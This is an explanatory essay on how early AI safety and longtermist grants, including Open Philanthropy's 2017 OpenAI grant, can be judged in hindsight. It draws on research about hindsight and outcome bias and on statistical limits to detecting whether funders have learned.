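# How early AI safety and longtermist grants have been judged in hindsight

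## The funders, their early grants and the problem of judging them

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field had very little money until about 2015, when a handful of philanthropic funders began to pay for research groups, fellowships and doctoral students. In 2017, one of them made a grant that came with a board seat at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Most of these funders accept some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many of the people who run them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

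The oldest of these grants are eleven years old, and funders, grantees and critics have started to judge them now that some of the results are in. But nobody can observe the result that matters most, a lower chance of catastrophe.

### Who gave the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. It grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, started Good Ventures, a foundation, in 2011. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?*, the two groups began working together in 2014 and made their first AI grants in 2015. Their joint project became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

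When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion through it. Most of that went to causes other than AI safety, such as malaria and farm animal welfare. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, counts about $336 million for AI safety, or 12% of the funder's total at that point. The share has grown since. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, estimates $400 million for 2025 alone and projects $1 billion for 2026.

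The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, takes donations from the public and from larger funders, and specializes in small grants to individuals. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 and had given about $53 million to AI safety by the same count. Its main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

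The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived of these funders. It opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that this removed several hundred million dollars a year that people in effective altruism had been expecting.

One funder's approval of another is weak evidence because money flows between them. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. The funders also have a stake in the industry whose risks they pay people to study. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving holds AI investments and has promised the foundation future equity from them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*,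 suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. Chen founded Manifund, another funder in the same small field.

### The early grants

The main early grants, with a few smaller ones that come up often in later arguments, were these:

- August 2015: Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, for a competition among AI safety research proposals.
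- August 2016: about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. A further $11 million or so, over five years, followed in 2021.
- 2016 and 2017: Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the mathematical theory of aligning AI with human goals, $500,000 and then $3.75 million over three years.
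- March 2017: Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.
- 2019: Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford that became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training program for AI safety researchers.
- April 2021: the Long-Term Future Fund paid out a round of 27 grants worth $1,650,795, from $2,491 for a single paper to $250,000 for one person's doctorate.
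- February to August 2022: the FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects.

Very few people made the early decisions. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky writes that he and Tuna approved every recommendation, and that the organization's main goal for 2016 was to give more money, with hiring a lower priority.

### Hits-based giving

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the theory behind grants like these. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million to prevent 500 deaths for certain, or spend it on a project with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both options prevent 500 deaths in expectation (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), and Open Philanthropy said it was indifferent between them. It would back work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the possible benefit was large enough. Karnofsky also suspected that much of the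 best philanthropy is likely to fail, with a few enormous successes making up for the failures, as in venture capital.

The evidence for this was mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Such cases show that hits happen but not how often, because Karnofsky picked them for having succeeded and nobody had counted the comparable bets that failed.

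Some implications of the theory make a funder harder to check. Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for hits should not demand strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He also argued that it should not put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since the best ideas might come from friends. He disclosed that he lived in a house with people from the effective altruism community. Outsiders would often think such a funder overconfident and underinformed, and Karnofsky conceded that they might be right. The safeguards he offered concern the funder's conduct. It should state its uncertainty, study the case against its own view, and not deceive or coerce people.

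The funder's current statement of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is milder. The organization expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It adds that its estimates probably err toward optimism, which is a practical reason to prefer safer grants. The disappointments it names include gene-drive research that has not yet saved lives from malaria and a push for pandemic preparedness money, most of which legislators never authorized. None of the successes or disappointments described in *Hits-Based Giving* is an AI safety grant.

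### Some terms, with grants to illustrate them

Judging a grant *ex ante* means judging it by what the funder could have known when making it. For example, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, four of the fund's six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher. Wentworth's later results, or lack of them, don't affect whether that score was reasonable in April 2021.

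Judged *ex post*, or by what happened afterwards, the Stanford project of 2019 looks excellent. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the program now trains around 100 people at a time and that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, discloses that his wife works for the program.

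That 80% is a *proxy outcome*, an early measure that a funder uses in place of the final goal. It also doesn't show how many of those alumni would have entered the field anyway. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund considered this in its 2021 round, when it gave $200,000 to David Krueger's new lab at Cambridge. It thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably fund the lab too, so it arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any such grant. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, also expected that the fund's earlier grants for doctorates had usually just helped people start sooner, since most talented students find funding elsewhere.

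The Krueger grant was also *field-building*, which means bringing people, skills and institutions into a field rather than solving its problems directly. Gleave hoped that a safety lab at a leading university would recruit students from outside effective altruism and shift the thinking of senior researchers.

A *feedback loop* brings results to a decision-maker in time to change later decisions. In the same round, the fund renewed its support for an Oxford doctoral student it had first paid in August 2019, so the managers could look at two years of work before paying again. Loops like this are common in grantmaking, but managers can learn from them only about the student's progress, not about the risk from AI.

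### Why the final goal gives almost no feedback

Seeing whether a catastrophe happens would tell a funder very little about whether a grant worked. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%, and that a certain grant, if it works, cuts that to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, it would then save eight million lives in expectation, which would make it a superb grant. The funder initially puts the probability that it worked at 50%. If the century passes without a catastrophe, that probability rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.901 / (0.901 + 0.900), or 50.03%. If the catastrophe happens and anyone survives to do the calculation, it falls to about 49.7%.

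Making more grants doesn't make them easier to judge, because a funder with a thousand grants still sees only one outcome for all of them. The funder also has to wait a long time for that outcome. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) contrasted Open Philanthropy's forecast of a 20% chance that a particular criminal justice campaign would succeed with its forecast of a 10% chance that a certain kind of advanced AI would arrive within 20 years. The campaign would succeed or fail fairly soon, but the AI forecast runs until 2036 unless the technology arrives first. That forecast also covers only whether the technology will exist, which is much easier to check than whether a grant made it safer.

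So funders use proxies instead. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful for goals such as reducing the risk of bioterrorism, and relies more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants against each other. Its biosecurity lead, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, told Inside Philanthropy that because pandemics are rare, his team looks for signs of progress such as the spread of technology that reduces indoor transmission of disease.

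With AI, it is not even certain whether a good result on a proxy measure means a grant helped or did harm. One commenter on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* argued that interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI models, may raise the risk of disaster, because models that people can steer are more useful and so attract more investment. Someone who believes this would count a successful interpretability grant as harmful, even if they agreed with its supporters about every paper and hire that came out of it.

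The results of a malaria charity are easier to judge. The Against Malaria Foundation reported on its website in October 2026 that it had funded about 474 million bed nets and protected about 853 million people. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes a $62.6 million grant for more than 16 million nets in four Nigerian states. The number of nets is also a proxy, because nobody observes a death that a net prevented, but researchers have used trials comparing places with and without nets to estimate how many lives are saved per net. Malaria also kills people every year (an estimated 610,000 in 2024), so there is a chance of noticing when a program stops working. This is roughly how Coefficient Giving can say that its health grants have saved over 100,000 lives. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much alignment papers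 reduce the risk of extinction.

### What an outsider could check

If nobody can measure the final result, a critic might count hits instead. Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to do this in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. Even if hits were easy to recognize, a skilled funder whose grants each had a 10% chance of being one would make 20 grants without a hit about 12% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that funder from one with a 5% hit rate would take about 430 grants from each, by the usual statistical standards. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the field, listed 226 AI safety grants for all of 2025.

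The alternative is to judge the decisions by what was known when they were made, and for that an outsider needs a record of the reasons at the time. These records are patchy. At Open Philanthropy in 2016, staff argued for a grant in an internal document, and other staff wrote the public version after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. The organization used to publish notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts, but this "didn't scale well", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund's detailed reports of 2021 are a better source, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the fund has not posted a payout report in a long time. Without such documents, people have to rely on memory, which is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was.

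Have the funders become better at choosing grants since 2015, and how could anyone, including the funders, tell?

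## How hindsight can pass for learning

Anyone who reads ten years of old grant files will draw lessons from them, and some of those lessons will be true. Others will come from hindsight bias, or from the related tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well, and both mistakes can feel like learning.

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) give an example that could easily be about a grant. A manager hires someone with solid credentials and recommendations, but the employee does poorly and the company fires them after a year. Senior managers then investigate, find several "warning signs", and give the manager a bad evaluation for missing them. Roese and Vohs think knowledge gained afterwards is useful when people apply it to current and future choices, but misleads them when they use it to judge someone who couldn't have had it.

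Funders find it hard to keep judgments about past grants separate from rules for future ones. A funder that concludes "We should have seen that this group wouldn't deliver" will often base its next rule on that claim. If the same warning signs were also in the files of groups that did deliver, both the claim and the rule are wrong.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the experiments that started this literature. Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. He asked how probable each of four possible outcomes had been, given the passage. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes, different for each group,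 as what really happened. For three of those groups, the sentence was false.

Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, with different events, outcomes and groups of students. In all 24, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

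He then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. The average gap was still 9.2 points, so this barely helped. Another group of 94 guessed what students who hadn't seen an ending would say. Among those who had seen one themselves, the gap was 8.7 points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students given no ending and 4.11 for students told of a Gurka victory. Similarly, when someone reviews a failed grant, the facts that fit the failure will stand out from the dozens in the file.

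Fischhoff also describes a study he did with Ruth Beyth on how people remember their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered their probabilities as higher than they were for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought hadn't. Many events that people had originally called extremely unlikely did happen, but their remembered predictions included almost no such cases.

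Fischhoff thought that hindsight could stop people from learning at all, because someone who remembers having more or less expected everything has no reason to change how they think. After a surprise, a funder can invent a lesson from details that only now look like warning signs, or it can decide that it saw the result coming and learn nothing.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a rerun of the second experiment, in which people try to ignore an outcome they know, with 890 participants. The effect was clear, at *d* = 0.60 (*d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation). *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference.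 Pooling all the study's comparisons gave a small effect of *d* = 0.12.

An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, records one success and two failures, the other failure being a 2024 study by Pinto. Both failures also measured depressive symptoms and report their main result in nearly the same words, so they may share data. None of the three repeats the Nixon study, which is the closest to a funder trying to remember what it expected. Hindsight bias of some size is probably real, but the 10-point error in a student's guess about the Gurkas is not a reliable estimate of the error in a grantmaker's memory, because grantmakers know their cases far better than the students did and have reputations to protect.

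### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias changes how probable an outcome seems. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge how good a decision was at the time by how it turned out. It can appear even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate a set of medical decisions. In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70. Seven of the eight students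 asked about this afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but all seven had shown the bias in their ratings.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story told them. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, in which participants rated each choice on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated this choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. What the rejected option would have paid also influenced their ratings. When the man took the $200 instead, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

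The last of the five experiments is the most relevant to a funder that delegates its grantmaking. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 at stake each time. In two versions, the other student first chose a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. When the other student won both times, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let them keep choosing, and one became less willing. When the other student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the student who lost had arguably played better, because losing with the unknown deck is a reason to switch, while winning with it is a reason to stay.

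Outcome bias has held up well in a replication. In the preregistered study *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was *d* = 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Both effects are large, but they come from a single scenario. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failed attempt to confirm a related finding, that luck changes people's judgments of how ethical a decision was.

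The larger study also complicates the idea that people are making a mistake by their own standards. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and they still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), as Baron and Hershey would have expected. But most participants thought the outcome should count, so much of the overall effect may come from a different view of what makes a decision good. A funder and its critics could likewise disagree without noticing, if one calls a grant "bad" because the reasoning was poor and the other because it did harm.

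Baron and Hershey give two cases where it makes sense to use outcomes to judge the quality of a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that there were reasons to worry. In a series of similar decisions, the results show what the odds really were. Both cases apply to early AI safety grants, since the records are patchy and the funders made many similar grants.

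But a single failure should count for little when failures are common. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a funder's true hit rate is 10% or 20%. One failed grant raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). One hit raises the probability of the higher rate more, from 50% to 67%. Real decision-makers don't seem to weigh results this carefully. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), who found that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss. This would have looked like good learning to a spectator, but the coaches did it even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn nothing from it.

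### Remedies that psychologists have tried

Telling people to ignore what they knew about the outcome did little to reduce hindsight bias in Fischhoff's experiments, and Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding outcome bias isn't enough to get rid of it.

Making people explain how things could have gone differently seems to work better. Roese and Vohs recommend this for hindsight bias. Someone reviewing a failed grant would have to write down how the project could have succeeded, given what was in the file, and someone reviewing a successful grant would have to explain how it could have failed. The Kellogg School of Management, where Roese works, is more cautious in its 2012 summary of their review, saying that the method may be effective "at least in some cases".

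A similar-sounding remedy appeared to backfire in a study described by Barnard College. Barnard psychologist Lisa Son asked people to imagine the state of mind of someone who didn't know the answer. They could recognize hindsight bias in others but couldn't recall their own earlier ignorance.

The timing of a remedy matters too. In *Debiasing Media Articles* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2021), 164 people each wrote an article about a dam, using newspaper reports. Some of them knew that the dam later collapsed. Ten coders, who didn't know which group each writer was in, rated how strongly each article suggested a coming disaster. Advice on avoiding hindsight bias worked when writers got it before they started, but had no effect when they got it for revising a finished draft. If this carries over to grantmaking, a funder that asks a colleague to check its finished retrospective for hindsight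 bias is asking too late.

Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating. For a grant, that would mean reading the original case for it before looking up the result.

The obvious remedy is to write down predictions in advance, but this may not change how expected the results seem afterward. Blank and colleagues (2026) asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their findings seemed to them. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that their answers were unrelated to whether they had registered their predictions beforehand (*r* = −0.01). The researchers chose whether to register, so this wasn't an experiment. But it suggests that a written prediction is useful because someone can look it up later, and that a funder gains little by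 recording predictions it never checks.

People who show hindsight bias may still have learned something. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people judged the values of objects and then learned some of the true values. Their memories of their first guesses shifted toward the true values, and their estimates for new objects also improved. Similarly, a grantmaker who says "I always had doubts about that one" may be wrong about the past and still be a better judge of the next application. Testing for that improvement requires checking how well the grantmaker judges new applications.

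### When experience makes people good judges

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is the usual starting point for asking whether ten years of grantmaking would be expected to produce good judgment. The paper brought together two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled experts at work. They concluded that how far to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it should be trusted.

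A predictable environment can still involve luck. In *Expertise*, Collins gives both chess and poker as examples, because some plays are better than others and the same signs keep the same meaning. The stock market is a bad environment for learning because prices already reflect most public information about their future movements.

Early AI safety grantmaking did not meet these conditions well, though some judgments met them better than others. A manager who funds a student can see within a year or two whether the student finished the work and published anything. Universities and employers make similar choices, so there is probably some regularity to learn. Renewals, like that of the Oxford student's grant in 2021, give feedback that could make a manager better at picking students.

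It is much harder to learn which research will reduce the risk from AI, because there is almost no feedback and the systems that researchers want to make safe are very different from those of 2016. A sign that predicted useful work then, such as a strong background in pure mathematics, may not predict it now.

Grantmakers had limited practice, too. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2021 round had 27 grants, and a serious chess player can play that many games in a weekend and know the result of every one. Grantmakers also see a biased sample of results, because they hear a lot about the people they funded and usually very little about those they turned down. A manager who wrongly rejects every applicant of a certain type can't discover the mistake from the results of the funded grants.

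This is awkward for hits-based giving, in which funders rely on their own judgment when the evidence is weak and experts disagree. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a funder's confidence in such a case deserves little weight. Experts and committees who judge the same proposals have no better feedback, so this doesn't show that the funder should do something else. But ten years of experience is weak evidence of skill, and a funder needs some other way to show that it has improved.

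### What would count as detectable learning

A funder has *detectably learned* if its later choices do better than its earlier ones on a standard fixed in advance, after allowing for more money, better applicants, an easier environment and changed values. Without a test like this, almost any funding history can be described as progress. A funder can still improve without meeting the definition if it made too few grants for the improvement to be detectable.

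A funder has to set the standard for success before looking at the results, because anyone with 20 measures to choose from will find some that went up. The standard also needs a time limit, such as results within three years of payment, because otherwise older grants will have had longer to succeed.

More money can make a funder's judgment seem to have improved or worsened when it hasn't. A funder that goes from 10 hits in 100 grants to 30 hits in 300 has three times as many successes but the same hit rate. A bigger budget also usually lowers the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. The hit rate could then fall even if the funder's judgment is as good as before or better.

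Better applicants can make a funder look more skilled even if it chooses the same way as before. Suppose that in 2017, 5% of applicants would have succeeded if funded, and 10% of the funder's picks did. By 2025 the field has grown, 10% of applicants would succeed if funded, and 20% of the funder's picks do. The funder's success rate has doubled, but in both years its picks were twice as likely to succeed as the average applicant.

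The environment matters most for proxies such as careers. When AI companies and nonprofits hire more safety researchers, more graduates of any training program will find jobs in safety. A program that placed 50% of its alumni in 2019 and 80% in 2025 may have become better at choosing people, or there may just be more jobs.

Changed values are harder to deal with. A funder that once cared most about mathematical theory and now cares most about policy will find its early grants disappointing and its recent ones good. It may have had excellent reasons to change its mind, and that could be the most important thing it has learned. But the comparison can't show this, because the funder is judging its old grants by its new priorities. Scoring the grants from both periods by both sets of priorities is a partial solution. If the later grants do better only by the new set, the funder's priorities have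 changed, but there is no evidence yet that it has become better at choosing grants that serve them.

Judging a reform by what happens next can also mislead for a statistical reason. Funders tend to reform after an unusually bad round of grants. Such a round is partly the result of bad luck, so the next one will probably be better even if the reform did nothing.

### How many grants it would take

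Suppose that all of these problems are solved, and that everyone agrees on which grants were hits. How many grants would it take to show that a hit rate had gone up? The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there isn't one, and to ask for an 80% chance of finding a difference that is real. For an early hit rate p₁ and a later one p₂, the number of grants needed in each period is roughly

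n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85. If the hit rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the squared difference is 0.01. This gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 grants in each period. If the rate rises from 10% to 15%, the result is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 683. A common variant of the formula gives 199 and 686, so about 200 and 690 are reasonable round numbers.

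The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2021 round had 27 grants. If a funder's hit rate doubled from 10% to 20% between two rounds of that size, comparing them would reveal the improvement less than one time in five. For an 80% chance of detection, the hit rate would have to rise from 10% to just over 40%.

Making more grants now only partly solves this, because a funder can't add to the grants it made in 2016. Even if it knew its later hit rate perfectly, it would need at least 70 early grants to detect a doubling of that rate (7.85 × 0.09 / 0.01 is about 71). Coefficient Giving's 226 AI safety grants in 2025 would be plenty for the later period, so the constraint is the number of early grants.

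In practice, a funder needs more grants than this, for two reasons. Grants to the same organization, or to people working on the same idea, tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information. If grants come in groups of five and the correlation within a group is 0.2, the funder needs 1.8 times as many, or about 360 in each period instead of 200. Reviewers also misjudge which grants were hits. If they miss half of the real hits and wrongly count 5% of the other grants as hits, a true rise from 10% to 20% looks like a rise from 9.5% to 14%, and detecting it takes about 800 grants in each period.

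Hits-based giving assumes a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few successes are worth more than everything else combined, but the analysis above treats all hits as equally valuable. Suppose nine out of ten hits are worth one unit each, and the tenth is worth 100. With a hit rate of 10%, only one grant in 100 is a giant hit, but those grants produce 92% of the value. The funder would most like to know whether its rate of giant hits has gone up. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 grants in each period.

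If a funder made 200 grants in each period and its rate of giant hits really doubled, the early period would still have at least as many giant hits as the later one about a quarter of the time. The early period would have none at all 13% of the time. In more extreme distributions, where the share of grants worth more than *x* falls no faster than 1/*x*², the variance is infinite and formulas like this one stop working for the average value of a grant.

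The more a funder's results depend on a few huge successes, as the theory of hits-based giving predicts, the less it can learn from adding up the value of its grants. A single huge success will dominate the total, and such a vivid success also tends to seem inevitable afterwards. Smaller, more frequent results are more useful for measuring improvement. If a funder predicts specific results for each grant and scores every prediction, even ordinary grants provide information about how well it forecasts. Open Philanthropy has scored some of its forecasts. However, a funder that forecasts well may not be good at finding huge successes.

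### Safeguards

A few simple practices would make it easier to distinguish learning from hindsight, but they take staff time and can be embarrassing.

- Written predictions. Before paying, the grantmaker writes down what should happen, by when, and with what probability. "This group will probably do good work" is no use, because almost any result will seem to fit it later. "70% that the group publishes two papers by June 2028" can turn out to be wrong. The Nixon study shows why memory is a bad substitute.
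- Dissent recorded at the time. Two of the Long-Term Future Fund's six managers did not give John Wentworth's 2021 grant the maximum score. If that grant comes to look like a triumph or a waste, people's memories of where they stood may drift. A record of each person's score and main reason would show who was right and whether they were right for the reason they gave. It would also show whether the same person had raised the same objection to grants that went well.
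- Re-scoring of old applications with the outcomes hidden. New reviewers score a mixture of funded and rejected applications from, for example, 2018, without names or results. If their scores predict success better than the original ones did, the funder's judgment may have improved. In a small field, the reviewers will recognize some of the applicants. They also know what has happened in AI since 2018, which would help them pick winners without being better judges of an uncertain future. So this test will tend to overstate learning, and a funder that fails it has a real problem.
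- Follow-up of rejected applicants. A funder should check what happened to the people it turned down, using the same measures and the same time limit as for its grantees. If both groups do equally well, either the funder can't tell them apart or its money makes no difference. If the grantees do better, the money itself may be the reason. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding bar helps with that, since they were about equally promising, and researchers who study science funding have used this method. Reviewers will need to watch for outcome bias here as well, because Baron and Hershey's participants thought less of a choice when the rejected option would have paid off.

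The first two work only if a funder starts before it knows the results. For the grants of 2015 to 2017, it is too late to add predictions or objections that nobody wrote down. A funder that kept its old applications could still re-score them and look up the people it rejected.

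## The 2017 OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is the most disputed of the early grants. One grant isn't enough to tell whether the funder's judgment has improved. But Open Philanthropy published its reasons in March 2017 and a critic published an objection within weeks, so people can judge much of the decision from what was written at the time.

### What Open Philanthropy expected

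In early 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory, a little over a year old, that wanted to build advanced AI for the benefit of everyone. Open Philanthropy gave it a three-year grant, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. The funder wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also expected that general support for OpenAI would probably do good apart from the partnership.

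Open Philanthropy acknowledged a past disagreement with OpenAI, which had at first stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. It no longer knew of any clear disagreements, but said new ones would not be surprising.

The funder also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. So two of the people best placed to advise the funder about OpenAI worked for OpenAI. The disclosure allowed readers to discount the funder's judgment, but it didn't give them an independent assessment of the grant.

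Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing the risks from advanced AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was "tangibly helping" it become one. Setting these questions in advance was good practice, but Open Philanthropy attached no probabilities or measurable results to them, and almost any record could fit "tangibly helping".

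Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews, though it may have carried them out in private. Someone who later searched its website and asked other people in effective altruism found none. The same person found no further grant to OpenAI in the funder's database and concluded that the review must have gone badly. The lack of another grant doesn't show this, because OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and could then raise far more from investors than from donors.

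### An objection from April 2017

Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the grant would do harm whether or not OpenAI's research mattered. If the research was on the path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), OpenAI's existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind was then widely seen as the leading AI laboratory, and Hoffman thought a laboratory with a comfortable lead would have time to stop and check its work. OpenAI's published results would also help competitors who cared less about safety.

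If the research was not on that path, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from groups working directly on the problem. He noted that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined, and that Karnofsky would spend much of his limited time for AI safety on OpenAI.

Hoffman disclosed that Christiano was a former housemate, and wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if his own opinion changed a lot. Readers disagreed with him at once. One said that safety-minded staff, and now Karnofsky, had already changed OpenAI so much that it was "open" in name only. Others said talk of a two-way race made no sense because Facebook, Google Brain and Microsoft had large research groups too. Andrew Schreiber agreed that a race was starting but thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol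 in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to start it in Asia.

Hoffman made his objection in 2017, so hindsight bias can't explain it, but its predictions had mixed success. There is now an arms race, and OpenAI is one of the leading competitors, but Hoffman thought that half of his argument was less likely to apply. He also suspected that OpenAI would make it harder for safety organizations to raise money in the long run. Funding for AI safety has instead grown greatly, although it might have grown even more without OpenAI.

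This objection is also subject to selection bias, since people still read it because later events made it look good. A critic who objected to every large grant would sometimes be right. But Hoffman's essay does show that the argument about racing was available to Open Philanthropy at the time. He cited earlier essays by Nick Bostrom and Scott Alexander on the dangers of open AI research.

### What happened next

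- February 2018: Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its best-known donor, left the board.
- 2019: OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.
- 2021: Karnofsky left the board. He cited a possible conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.
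- November 2023: four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Toner then left the board.
- May 2024: journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice.
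- October 2025: OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.
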